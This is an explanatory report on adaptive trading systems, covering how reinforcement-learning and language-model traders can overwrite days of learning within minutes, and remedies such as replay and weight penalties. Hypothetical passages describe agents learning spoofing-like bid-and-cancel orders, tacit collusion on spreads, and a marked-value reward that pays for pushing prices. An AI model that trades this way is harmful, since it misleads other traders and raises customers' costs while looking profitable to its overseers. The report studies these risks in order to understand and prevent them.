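# Adaptive trading systems in live markets: how harmful behaviour can be learned within minutes

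## What an adaptive trading system is and what counts as a bad habit

An adaptive trading system is a trading program that keeps changing its decision rule in response to new data after a firm has put it into use. Most older trading programs are frozen systems, meaning that their rule is written or trained beforehand and stays the same while they trade. A firm can therefore use a frozen system's past results as evidence about the rule that will trade tomorrow, though the market may have changed by then. If an adaptive system has been profitable for ten days, those profits came from a series of rules, and the one now in use may be only a few minutes old.

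The claim examined here is that an adaptive trading system can trade well for days and then learn harmful behaviour within minutes, so its past results do not show what it will do in the next few minutes. The point about past results follows almost directly from the definition of an adaptive system. The claims that the system can learn harmful behaviour, and that it can do so within minutes, need separate evidence.

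### The market in which it trades

On an electronic exchange, buyers and sellers trade through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2018) gives an example in which the highest price anyone offers to pay (the best bid) is 100.00 and the lowest price at which anyone will sell (the best ask) is 100.50. The gap of 0.50 is the bid-ask spread, and the point halfway between, 100.25, is the mid-price. Only 13 units are for sale at 100.50, so a trader who wants 20 at once has to buy the other 7 at 101.00, which raises the best ask to 101.00. The effect of a trader's own order on the price is called market impact.

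A pension fund with a million shares to buy faces the same problem on a larger scale. Trade execution means splitting such an order into pieces and timing them well. The trade publication Verdict describes one execution system, Aiden, from the Canadian bank RBC. Aiden aims for the volume-weighted average market price over a period to limit slippage, the difference between the price a trader intended and the price they got.

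Market makers offer to buy and sell at the same time, and earn the difference between the two prices. In the book above, a market maker who bids 99.50 and asks 101.00 for 100 units earns 150 if both orders trade. If only the bid trades, the market maker is left holding 100 units (an inventory) and loses money if the price falls.

### One cycle of a learning market maker

Spooner and Savani built a market maker that uses reinforcement learning, meaning it learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the designers choose, and in the simplest version it is profit.

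In each cycle, the program first observes its inventory and the position of its own quotes. It can also observe the spread, the latest price move, the balance of buy and sell orders, and the volatility. It then picks one of ten actions. Nine are pairs of quotes, which can be tight or wide and level or skewed to one side. The tenth is a market order that clears the inventory. The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the observation.

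Suppose the program has quoted 99.50 and 101.00. A large sell order uses up the better bids and fills the program's bid for 100 units, and the book then refills around the old mid-price of 100.25. The program has bought at 0.75 below the mid-price, so its reward is 75. It also now holds 100 units, and its reward includes every further price move on them in full. If the mid-price moves by 1.00 in the next interval, the next reward is −100 for a fall or +100 for a rise, and that gain is more than the program earned from quoting, which is its job.

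The last step is the update. Many such systems keep an estimate, Q, of the reward that each action brings in each situation. Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making*, a review of 167 articles, give a standard rule for correcting it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the next situation. The "max" term is the highest estimate for any action in that next situation, and γ discounts future reward. The bracket is an error, equal to what the action now appears to be worth minus the old estimate. The step size, α, sets how much of that error goes into the new estimate.

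As an invented example, suppose the old estimate for this pair of quotes is 10, the best estimate for the next situation is also 10, and γ is 0.97. The error is 75 + 9.7 − 10, or 74.7. With a step size of 0.001, the value that Spooner and Savani used, the estimate rises from 10 to about 10.07. With a step size of 0.5, it rises to 47.35, so a single fill is enough to move it above another pair of quotes that had ranked highest with an estimate of 40. (Spooner and Savani's program also shares its estimates between similar situations, which this calculation leaves out.) With large steps, a handful of recent trades can outweigh days of earlier ones.

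The program could have chosen quotes with an estimate of 10 when others stood at 40 because learners of this kind sometimes try an action that looks worse to find out whether it is. Hoque and colleagues point out that such exploration is expensive in finance, where a poor trial loses real money.

### Four arrangements, and which of them can change within minutes

A firm can run the update step before trading starts, every few weeks, or after every fill.

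A frozen system stops learning before it places its first live order. Markets Media's *Algos Learn to Adapt Via Machine Learning*, an undated trade-press article, describes the traditional form as a static set of parameters that somebody has checked against historical data. A frozen system's orders can still change from second to second because its inputs do, but its policy stays fixed. Product descriptions often leave unclear whether the policy changes during live trading. According to RBC Borealis' *About Aiden*, Aiden learns from its experiences in the market and adjusts to changing conditions in real time. That could describe a network whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) change during the trading day. It could also describe a frozen network that reacts to new inputs, of which Aiden has more than 200, according to Verdict.

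Under scheduled retraining with human approval, the firm fits a new version to recent data and a person decides whether it replaces the old one. The head of one software vendor told Markets Media that re-tuning can happen regularly or only once a model begins to underperform. Another executive in the same article wanted a human "validator" to check any machine-made strategy before it starts, in case a naive error causes massive losses. A bad version can do damage within minutes of its release, but the firm knows in advance when that period will be because the system does not change between releases.

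Online learning means that the model updates after each new observation or small batch while it is in use. Dempster and Leemans (2004), in *An Automated FX Trading System Using Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, designed a currency trader that learns this way and tested it on one-minute euro-dollar prices from 2000 to 2002. It adjusted its weights each period and used the new weights to recalculate its position before acting, so one price move could alter both the rule and the trade within the same minute. Lazov (2023), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Trader without Offline Training*, pursued a version with no prior training on stored data. Online learning can change a policy within minutes by design, but the change may be small or harmless.

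The fourth and newer arrangement is the language-model agent, a program in which a large language model reads market information, reasons in text and places orders. The model's weights usually stay fixed because, as *Memento-Skills* (2026) explains, continual retraining is costly and complex. The agent's policy still changes with the text that the model reads before acting, which includes notes on its earlier trades. *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) presents a trading agent of this kind that revises its stored experience according to how its trades turned out. Some language-model traders do change their weights. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, treats fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and learning from context as separate routes of adaptation.

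A persistent memory can considerably change how a language model trades. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMACE*, ran five models with and without one for about 30 days of paper trading (simulated orders at live prices). One of them, Qwen3-Max, gained 6.83 per cent without memory and 0.33 per cent with it. Part of the reason is that the account with memory kept retrieving its own rules about holding on to slightly losing positions and trimming winners, and sat out a rally in the cryptocurrency SOL that the other account bought into. Those rules are not clearly a bad habit, because the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of intervals was smaller with memory (0.32 per cent, against 0.70 per cent without), as it was for the other four models. Each comparison also rests on one pair of accounts in one month, so luck may explain some of the gap in returns.

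An agent of this kind could change within minutes if it trades every minute and writes a note after each trade, since nothing in the mechanism prevents it. The LiveMACE experiment cannot show whether this happens, because its agents made decisions every four hours. The lesson in a note may also be wrong. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026) cautions that noisy returns can hide which decision caused a gain or a loss, and *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls it "procedural drift" when an agent's memory reinforces a poor way of doing things until it becomes fixed.

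### Four kinds of bad habit

In this report, a bad habit is a learned pattern of trading that loses money, breaks market rules or destabilises the market, and that the system repeats because its reward favours the pattern or once seemed to.

**Loss-making habits** are the best documented in this early literature. When Spooner and Savani rewarded their market maker with plain profit, it learned to hold large, one-sided inventories, in effect betting on the direction of the price. On HSBC shares it lost money on average in the test period, and its daily results varied widely (a mean of −12.45 with a standard deviation of 155.31, in units of ten thousand market spreads). They then cut the reward for inventory gains by 60 per cent and left inventory losses at full size. In the worked example above, the +100 would become +40 and the −100 would stay. The mean on HSBC shares rose to 13.88 and the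 standard deviation fell to 10.60. On several other shares, average profit fell but the results were far steadier. The habit is well established, but the study doesn't establish how quickly it forms in a live market, because the simulation replayed order books from 2010 and training ran through 1,000 simulated trading days. Designers still guard against the habit. In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Cheridito and Weiss (2026) build inventory control into their system's aim.

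For the other three kinds, hypothetical cases will do for now.

**Manipulative habits** mislead other traders. Suppose an execution system has shares to sell and, while exploring, places a large bid and cancels it a moment later. Other traders take the bid for real demand and raise their own bids. The system sells at a better price, and the update raises its estimate of the whole sequence's value. After enough repetitions, its orders look just like spoofing (placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand), even though no programmer told it to deceive anyone.

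**Collusive habits** require at least two systems. Suppose two adaptive market makers quote prices for the same share, and whenever one narrows its spread, the other does too, so both earn less. Each may learn to keep its spread wide. Their customers then pay more on every trade, even though the two systems have never exchanged a message.

**Shock-amplifying habits** make a sudden price move worse. If every small dip in a morning turns into a larger one, a system may learn to sell as soon as a dip begins. In a thin market, its own sales deepen the fall, and sales by other programs that have learned the same response deepen it further.

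A loss-making habit eventually shows up in the accounts. Manipulative and collusive habits, such as spoofing and wide spreads, raise profit for as long as they work, so a firm that watches only profit would take the change for an improvement. Another part of Zhao and colleagues' experiment offers a mild, legal parallel. They gave the agents hard limits, including caps on borrowing and on the share of the account in any single asset. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 finished with nearly the same return, 5.77 and 5.74 per cent, but their pass rates on the hard limits were 0.877 and 0.682, a difference that the returns alone would not have shown.

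### Learned fault, coding error and stale model

Dempster and Leemans say it is common knowledge among traders that automated systems often work for a while and then "suddenly stop being profitable". That observation dates from 2004 and covers all kinds of automated systems, and at least three different faults cause the same loss of profitability, so it lends little support to the claim about learning.

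A coding error is a mistake in what people wrote, such as a swapped plus and minus that makes the program buy where it should sell. The error may have no effect until a rare input triggers it, which can look like a sudden change of behaviour, but the program has learned nothing. A stale model is a frozen system in a market that has changed. Its rule made money last month, but the conditions that made it profitable have gone. A learned bad habit differs from both because the policy itself has changed, through updates that worked as their designers intended.

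A firm that keeps checkpoints (saved copies of the model) can often tell whether a fault comes from learning or from the code or market. It gives yesterday's copy and today's the same recorded market data and starting position, with learning switched off and any random choices held equal. If the two place different orders and the code hasn't changed, learning has changed the policy. If they place the same orders, the fault lies in the code or the market, and the firm has to compare those orders with what the designers intended.

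Some bad habits are learned because of a coding error. If a programmer forgets to subtract trading fees from the reward, an adaptive system may learn to trade far too often. Going back to an earlier checkpoint without correcting the reward would only lead the system to learn the same behaviour again. Dempster and Leemans found that large jumps in exchange rates, for instance when a central bank intervened, could make their learning algorithm unstable, so they had to shrink all the weights whenever one reached a set limit. Their system also earned more slowly on later data, up to January 2004, and they suspected that the market had become more efficient. Since a change in the market can also reduce an adaptive system's profits, a drop in profits doesn't prove that the system has learned something harmful.

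## Theory: how days of good learning can be overwritten in minutes

A system that learns online stores its experience as a set of numbers, and every new trade alters some of them. For the simplest learner of this kind, a running average, a short calculation gives the share of three good days that survives one more minute of trading. The update is:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × new observation

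Here a is the step size. Traders use the same formula to smooth prices and call it an exponential moving average. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (Fernández Vicente, 2025) includes it in that form. The Q-learning rule has the same form, and its new observation is what the action now appears to be worth.

### What three days count for after one more minute

Each update multiplies the weight of everything learned before it by 1 − a. After n updates, all earlier experience has a combined weight of (1 − a)^n, and the n newest observations have the rest.

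A system that makes ten updates a second makes 702,000 over three trading days of 6.5 hours each. One more minute adds 600, less than 0.1 per cent of the total. But with a step size of 0.01, the three days then keep only 0.24 per cent of the weight, so the last minute outweighs them by more than 400 to 1. With a step size of 0.001 they keep 55 per cent, and with 0.0001 they keep 94 per cent.

How much a system forgets depends on how many updates it makes, not on how much time passes. A system that updates once a minute, as one trading on one-minute prices might, takes ten hours to make 600 updates. If its owner speeds it up to ten updates a second without changing the step size, its memory becomes 600 times shorter in clock time.

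Once past experience has lost its weight, a misleading minute can do harm because the three days before it no longer keep the estimate from shifting. If the latest minute resembles those three days, the estimate hardly moves and the lost weight does no harm.

### What a smaller step costs

A smaller step preserves more of what was learned earlier, but it delays the response to a real change. Suppose the true value of an action moves to a new level and stays there. After n updates, the estimate has covered a fraction 1 − (1 − a)^n of the distance to the new level. After 1/a updates that fraction is about 63 per cent, so 1/a is a fair measure of the delay.

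A larger step, in turn, lets in more noise. Suppose the true value is steady and the observations are independent, with variance σ². Once the estimate has settled down, its variance V must be the same before and after an update:

V = (1 − a)² V + a² σ², which gives V = σ² × a / (2 − a)

A plain average of N observations has variance σ²/N. The running average is therefore as noisy as a plain average of the last 2/a − 1 observations, or 199 when a is 0.01.

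The table below gives the figures for ten updates a second. The last column is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by that of one observation.

| Step size | Weight of earlier experience after 1 minute | After 1 hour | Delay (1/a updates) | Noise in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.24% | almost none | 10 seconds | 0.071 |
| 0.001 | 55% | almost none | 1 min 40 s | 0.022 |
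| 0.0001 | 94% | 2.7% | about 17 minutes | 0.007 |
| 0.00005 | 97% | 17% | about 33 minutes | 0.005 |
| 0.000003 | 99.8% | 90% | about 1.4 trading days | 0.001 |

Even a step size of 0.0001, which looks safe over a minute, erases almost everything learned in the three days after an hour. Researchers call this conflict between keeping old knowledge and adapting to new data the stability–plasticity trade-off. A designer can shrink the step size over time, as the standard proofs that Q-learning finds the right answer require, but the system eventually barely adapts to new data. Hoque and colleagues also caution that the usual guarantees may not hold when the market's dynamics change.

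### Why a minute of trades is weak evidence

The noise matters more because good policies earn little on each trade. For example, if a policy earns an average of 0.01 standard deviations per trade and the standard deviation is $100, its average profit is $1 per trade.

The average of n independent trades has a standard error, or typical distance from the true average, of 1/√n standard deviations. A common threshold for taking a result seriously is an average profit two standard errors above zero. If the true average profit is 0.01 standard deviations, it equals two standard errors when 0.01 = 2/√n, which gives n = 40,000. Even with 40,000 trades, the measured average would fall short of the threshold by chance about half the time.

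At ten trades a second, 40,000 trades take 67 minutes. One minute contains only 600 trades, so the standard error of the average profit per trade is 0.041, about four times the good policy's profit of 0.01. The good policy would therefore lose money in about 40 per cent of minutes, and a bad policy that loses 0.01 per trade would make money about as often.

Choosing among several actions makes the problem worse. Suppose a market maker has ten equally good actions and spreads its 600 trades evenly over them, so that each gets 60. On average, the luckiest action will appear to earn about 0.2 standard deviations per trade, 20 times its true value. Q-learning uses the highest estimate both to choose actions and to update other estimates, so it tends to favour whichever action has just been lucky.

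According to the table, the step size must fall to 0.00005 before the noise drops to half of this policy's profit, and the delay is then about 33 minutes. No running average can both follow a change within a minute and distinguish so small a profit from zero. Large effects take far fewer trades to detect, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A loss of 0.1 standard deviations per trade can be detected by the same test after only 400 trades, or 40 seconds. Fast learning is reasonable when the change is real and large, but a small step size prevents it in that case too.

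### Why neural networks are less predictable

The calculation so far leaves out a safeguard in simple Q-learning systems, which keep a table with a separate entry for each action in each situation and update only the entry they have just used. If 600 updates fall evenly on 100 entries, each entry gets six, and at a step size of 0.01 its old value keeps 94 per cent of its weight. Entries for a market crash do not change while the market is calm.

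A neural network computes every estimate from the same weights instead of storing each one in a separate entry, so an update for one situation also moves the estimates for others. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls these unintended changes "churn". The step size scales the change in the weights, but the effect on the orders also depends on the rest of the network, so the table above can't be used to determine a network's memory.

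Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured the effect in programs that learned Atari video games (*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, 2022). After a single update, a program's preferred action changed in roughly 10 per cent of all situations. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, it still changed in about 5 per cent. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a 10 per cent change would take, the median guess was 1,000. Preferred actions changed far less often when the researchers replaced the deep network with a linear model.

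Churn helped the programs explore and did not ruin their scores. It fell when the researchers widened the gap between the best and second-best estimates, so near-ties seem to cause part of it. Thin profits per trade would produce many near-ties in a trading network, although results from video games cannot show how many orders would change.

Churn can go unnoticed if the changes cancel out. If they add up, they may cause catastrophic forgetting, which *The stability-plasticity dilemma* defines as a network completely forgetting earlier information when exposed to new information. It attributes the problem to the network storing many things in the same weights. In Fernández Vicente's simulations, a market maker that kept learning forgot badly at a step size of 0.1 and did better at 0.05.

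Recent trades are especially likely to overwrite earlier learning because they resemble one another. During a one-minute price rise, hundreds of updates can push the same weights in the same direction, whereas updates from a random selection of the past three days' trades would partly cancel out. Similar trades also provide less evidence. If each result has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it, 0.81 with the one before that, and so on, 600 trades give about as much information about the average result as 32 independent ones.

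Exploration can also mislead a system, because a poor action tried during a favourable price move receives a high reward. If the system stores its estimates in a table, the error stays in one entry until later trials correct it, but in a neural network it can also raise the estimate for the same action in situations where the system has never tried it.

### Mixing old data into each update

The most direct remedy for forgetting is replay. The system stores past observations, actions and rewards, and each update uses a mix of stored and new data.

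Suppose a pair of quotes earned an average of 2 per trade over three days and lost 8 per trade in the last minute. If half of every batch is old, the estimate moves towards −3, the average of the two. If nine-tenths is old, it moves towards +1, and the policy survives the bad minute. But the estimate would also stay near +1 if the market had changed for good and every later trade was going to lose 8. The designer therefore faces the same choice as with the step size, but makes it by deciding how much old data to use and how long to keep it. The stored data can also mislead, because it may include trades from market conditions that no longer exist or from harmful behaviour that nobody has noticed yet.

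Replay also works less smoothly than its final results suggest. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested image-recognition networks after every update, whereas most researchers had tested only at the end of each task. Even with replay, accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed when a new task began, then partly recovered. In one test with 20 successive tasks, the worst fall within any ten updates averaged 56.6 percentage points. De Lange and colleagues named this temporary collapse the stability gap and also found it with several other remedies for forgetting.

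Ten updates would take one second in the trading example, though a switch between sets of images may be more abrupt than most changes in a market. De Lange and colleagues also warn that an adversary who controls the incoming data could deliberately cause such a collapse, and in a market other traders supply much of the data.

Storing more data does not prevent sharp drops in performance on earlier tasks. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports severe drops even with full replay, in which the network keeps training on all its earlier data. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) reports the same in programs that learn by trial and error. The programs learned to balance a pole in tasks that differed only in how the observations were coded. All four learning algorithms performed sharply worse on an earlier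 task after at least one switch, even though training on it continued, and then recovered partly or fully.

Performance may drop suddenly even without a change of task. *Chunking* (2023) found such drops when a network moved on to a new batch of the same kind of data. A temporary drop does little harm in a laboratory, but a trading system that places orders during one keeps any losses after its performance recovers.

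### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no store of old data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed it as a way to slow down learning on the weights that matter most for old tasks. After training on an old task, the method records each weight's value, θ*, and an importance score, F. Training on new data then minimises:

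total loss = loss on new data + (λ/2) × Σ F × (θ − θ*)²

The sum runs over all the weights, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The score F is based on how strongly the network's predictions respond to a small change in the weight.

Suppose a model has one weight, θ, with an old value of 0, and the loss on new data is ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1. The sum of this loss and the penalty is lowest at θ = 1/(1 + λF), so the weight settles at 0.1 if λF is 9 and at 0.99 if λF is 0.01. When λF is 9, the penalty keeps the weight at 0.1 for as long as the new loss and the penalty stay the same, whereas a small step size alone would only slow the move from 0 to 1.

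The method reduces forgetting in simple tests. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, a replication under the original title, confirmed this on altered images of handwritten digits, though the method slightly impaired the learning of new tasks. Its main weakness is the importance score, which Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, show falls close to zero when a network is confidently right. In the networks they analyse, the score depends on the square of the prediction error. A correct answer given with 99 per cent confidence contributes 0.01², or 0.0001, while one given with 60 per cent confidence contributes 0.16, 1,600 times as much. The weights that produce the network's most confident correct answers can therefore get the least protection. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information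 in Continual Learning* (2025) adds that the most common way of computing the score is a crude approximation.

EWC also works best with clear tasks, which a market lacks. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) restricts its tests to task-incremental learning, where the network knows which task it faces, because earlier work found that EWC performs poorly in other settings. Nobody tells a trading system when one kind of market ends and another begins, so its designers have to decide when to record the values to protect. If they record them after the system has learned a harmful behaviour, the penalty will help preserve that behaviour.

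Protecting old learning also leaves less capacity for new learning. *NORACL* (2026) shows that, in a simplified network of fixed size, the share of new information EWC can store shrinks as tasks accumulate.

Fernández Vicente tried both remedies on his simulated market maker. EWC earned a mean reward of 3,823 with λ at 1 and 3,120 with λ at 10. Replay with equal parts of old and new data earned 2,884, and a frozen copy earned 3,240. Either remedy can help, but a badly chosen setting can leave a firm worse off than stopping the learning altogether.

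### The case for never stopping

Freezing the system also has a drawback, and Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that it is usually the wrong choice. They object to what they call "train-then-fix", in which developers train a policy, freeze it and retrain it once its results become unacceptable. Performance then falls slowly and jumps back at each retraining. Between retrainings, the system receives a reward signal that could have improved it, but the signal goes unused.

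The paper's claim covers "measurable deployment", where the system cannot reach the best possible policy with the capacity, time and data it has, and still receives a reward signal after release. A program that has solved checkers does not meet the first condition and can safely stop learning. Trading appears to meet both, and the paper mentions it as a field where updates that wait for human decisions may be inadequate, because performance has no upper limit. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which a learner with a fixed step size beat one that settled on an answer. In one of them, the environment did not change, but the learner's observations left out some relevant information.

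Behdin and colleagues name four sources of change after deployment, and all four exist in markets:

- **The system's own actions.** A recommendation system changes its users' tastes, and markets respond to automated trading. Market impact is a direct example. It also means that some of the price moves from which a system learns are its own doing.
- **Outside changes in the surroundings.** These include seasons, new regulations and market shifts. They make the best case for adaptation, because a frozen rule can go stale. They don't all call for the same speed, since a new regulation may arrive with months of notice and a price shock with none.
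- **Changing goals.** A trading firm may decide to take less risk. People make that decision and know when they made it, so they can retrain the system and test it before release.
- **Situations that never came up in training.** A market crash may be one. It is also rare, so the system has little evidence from which to learn. At a step size of 0.01 and ten updates a second, one minute of the crash would replace almost everything learned in calmer markets.

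The paper's success stories differ from trading in ways that affect how quickly good learning can be overwritten. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers, handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from whether users accept its suggestions. Its makers release an updated model every 1.5 to 2 hours and report 21 per cent fewer suggestions with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If requests arrived evenly, each update cycle would cover at least 25 million of them, compared with 600 trades in the one minute of the trading example. A bad suggestion also does little harm to the user. Cursor Tab's updates are closer to very frequent scheduled retraining than to a policy that changes after every trade.

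The ride-hailing company Lyft is a better match. Its system pairs drivers with riders and updates its estimates from the results in real time. Every pairing moves a driver and so changes later choices, much as a trade changes the order book. Lyft credits the system with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. But Lyft runs the platform, and drivers and riders have less to gain from misleading it than rival traders have from misleading a market maker. Lyft also ran long trials that alternated between policies before the global launch. Its researchers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". A trading firm could run similar trials, but it would need about 80,000 independent trades with each policy to distinguish two whose average profits differ by 0.01 standard deviations.

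The remaining evidence comes from robots. Policies trained in simulation often fail on real machines, whose joints wear and whose sensors are noisy. In the paper's own experiment, a program swings up a pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. Frozen copies of the policy fail as the friction grows, but the version that keeps learning can still cope. With an ordinary pendulum, later frozen copies do just as well as the learner. However, the rust in this experiment only gets worse, and the reward at each step directly measures how upright and steady the pendulum is, whereas the profit on one trade is a far noisier measure of a trading policy.

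Behdin and colleagues respond to the objection that a frozen policy is safer because its owners can test it thoroughly. They argue that the world changes around the policy, so it either degrades or needs human intervention, and both carry risks. They also recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy for when the learner behaves unexpectedly. Their argument is stronger against a system that stays frozen for years than against one retrained every week, and Behdin and colleagues concede that periodic retraining is a legitimate way of learning. The remaining disagreement is over who decides when the policy changes. They want the system to decide, because human decisions limit how fast and in what direction it can adapt.

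The argument for continual learning doesn't set a minimum learning speed. A trading system with a step size of 0.000003 never stops learning, yet one bad minute would replace only 0.2 per cent of its experience. The paper also limits its position to cases where the reward signal "exists and can be trusted". A trading system can measure its profit every second, but with a profit of 0.01 standard deviations per trade, it needs tens of thousands of trades before that signal can be trusted. The case for continual learning is therefore much stronger for updates that draw on weeks of trading than for updates that rewrite the policy based on the last minute.

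## Theory: how a system's own trades and other traders can teach it the wrong lesson

Chance errors shrink as data accumulate, but an error caused by the system's own trades does not, because every new trade adds to it. Suppose a system forecasts that a share will rise over the next minute and buys some. Its orders push the price up. The system records this rise like any other, and the next update treats it as evidence that the forecast was right. The system then forecasts a bigger rise and buys more.

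The firm could try to subtract the system's own market impact from the data before each update, but that impact is hard to detect. Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer report in *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation* (2012) that the effect of a modest order is almost invisible among other price moves, and that the price quite often moves the other way.

### When retraining settles and when it runs away

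Performative prediction is the theory of models that change the data they learn from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with the example of a bank that charges a borrower high interest because its model predicts a default. The high interest then makes a default more likely. The paper also mentions stock prices, which move when traders act on predictions of them.

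Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a version simple enough to work out by hand. His example is a video platform, but the formula also fits a price forecast:

new forecast = s + b × old forecast

Here s is the price rise that would have happened anyway, and b is the extra rise that the system's purchases cause for each cent it forecasts. Suppose s is 1 cent and the first forecast is zero. If b is 0.5, the next forecasts are 1, 1.5 and 1.75 cents, and they settle at 2. If b is 1.2, they are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and they keep growing. b can also be negative, because a price often falls back after a burst of buying, and the fall may come in the minute that the forecast covers. If b is −1.2, the forecasts are 1, −0.2, 1.24 and −0.49, and the swings keep getting wider.

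Retraining therefore settles when a change in the forecast changes the outcome by a smaller amount, because each correction is then smaller than the last. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles under a more general condition of this kind, which limits how strongly the data respond to the model. They also show that retraining can fail to settle when the response exceeds that limit. In one of their examples, the model alternates between two answers forever.

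A system that has settled can still be wrong. With b at 0.5, it forecasts a rise of 2 cents and the price rises by 2 cents, so comparing forecasts with outcomes shows no error. But the system's own buying causes half of the rise, and selling may reverse that half. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) gives other simple cases in which retraining settles on a bad solution, and finds that with limited data it may not settle at all.

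The loop matters for the claim about sudden failure because b depends on the market as well as on the system. Caccioli and colleagues give a rule for the average impact, I, of a large order that a trader splits up and executes at a reasonable pace:

I = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Q is the size of the order, V is the day's trading volume, σ is the daily volatility and Y is a constant close to 1. If a share has a daily volatility of 2 per cent, an order for 1 per cent of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.2 per cent, and an order for 4 per cent moves it by about 0.4 per cent. Impact is expected to be much larger than the rule predicts in extreme conditions, such as the flash crash of 2010. If the system's usual orders start to move the price 2.4 times as far as before, b goes from 0.5 to 1.2. A system that had been stable for days would then run away, even though nobody had changed its code or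 step size.

How fast the forecast grows depends on how often the system learns. With b at 1.2 and a full retraining each round, the forecast passes 5 cents (five times the true figure) in the fourth round. That takes four minutes if a round lasts a minute, and four weeks if the firm retrains weekly. An online learner moves its forecast only part of the way towards the new estimate at each update. At ten updates a second, it reaches 5 cents after about 6 minutes with a step size of 0.001, and after about 35 seconds with 0.01. These figures assume that the price responds to each new forecast at once and that no position limit stops the growth.

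Small steps stop the widening swings because the forecast no longer overshoots, but when b is above 1, they only slow the growth. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) examines when to release updates if a learner receives data one sample at a time. Releasing them too often can shift the data so much that the model has trouble settling, but the model cannot settle at all if no update is ever released.

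Hardt's remedy is a penalty on large forecasts, which divides the right-hand side of the formula by 1 + d. Retraining then settles whenever the absolute value of b is less than 1 + d. With b and d both at 1.2, the forecast settles at 1 cent, the true figure. But when the market returns to normal and b falls to 0.5, the same penalty lowers the forecast to 0.59 cents, and the system passes up trades that would have been profitable.

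A firm that knew b could adjust the penalty. Hardt shows that two successive retrainings are enough to find b. In the runaway example, the forecast rose by 1 cent and then by 1.2 cents, so b is 1.2, the ratio of the second rise to the first. The method works only if everything else stays the same between the two rounds, and a firm can't guarantee that in a live market.

Human investors produce a similar loop in live markets. *Ponzi Funds* (2024) describes how money flowing into an investment fund pushes up the prices of its holdings, and the resulting returns attract more money. In one group of funds, 2 to 3 per cent of the volume of flows came from investors chasing returns that earlier flows had caused. This is evidence that the loop exists, though people deciding where to invest their savings react far more slowly than a trading program.

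### A reward that pays for moving the price

A system with no forecast can learn to push prices if its reward counts paper gains. Firms commonly value what they hold at the latest market price, which accountants call marking to market. Suppose an agent holds 10,000 shares priced at $50.00, and every 100 shares bought raises the price by one cent, while every 100 sold lowers it by one cent. If the agent buys 100 more shares, the price rises to $50.01 and the agent's holding gains about $100 in marked value.

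The agent would have to sell to collect that gain, and its sales would push the price down again. The table compares the two measures of profit. Each trade is priced halfway between the prices before and after it, and the spread is left out.

| | Shares held | Price | Gain in marked value | Gain if the agent sells everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 purchase | 10,100 | $50.01 | $100.50 | $0 |
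| After 100 purchases | 20,000 | $51.00 | $15,000 | $0 |

The last column compares selling everything after the purchases with selling the original 10,000 shares straight away. The agent ends up with $495,000 either way. With a two-cent spread, making the 100 purchases and later selling the shares it bought would leave it $200 worse off.

With a reward based on marked value, the agent receives $100.50 for buying and nothing for waiting, so the update raises its estimate of the value of buying. Each purchase also makes the next one more rewarding, because the next one-cent rise applies to more shares. At one purchase a second, the agent reaches the bottom row of the table in 100 seconds. An agent that started with 1,000 shares would earn only about $10 from its first purchase, so this effect is strongest for a system whose holdings are already large relative to the market.

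In principle, the sale corrects the error, because the falling price brings negative rewards that cancel the earlier gains. But an agent that hasn't sold yet has no experience of those losses. Even after it sells, it gives them less weight, because learners of this kind discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.97 and one decision a second, a loss that arrives a minute after the purchase counts for only 16 per cent of its size. The bad habit looks profitable for longer if the agent can put off selling. Spooner and Savani's remedy for risky inventories, which cut the reward for inventory gains by 60 per cent, would still give a reward of about $40 for the first purchase.

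Caccioli and colleagues propose valuing a position at what it would probably fetch if the owner sold all of it. In the example, the reward for buying would then be zero, less the spread. For real markets, where they find that impact follows the square-root rule, their formula is:

value = price × number of shares × (1 − ⅔ I)

If a position equals 4 per cent of a day's volume and the daily volatility is 2 per cent, its value after allowing for the price impact of selling it is about 0.27 per cent below its marked value. This correction matters more when the owner has borrowed to buy. For a fund whose assets are worth nine times its own capital, Caccioli and colleagues calculate that selling everything will probably bankrupt it if the whole sale would push the price down by more than about a sixth. Marked values do not show this risk while the fund is still buying.

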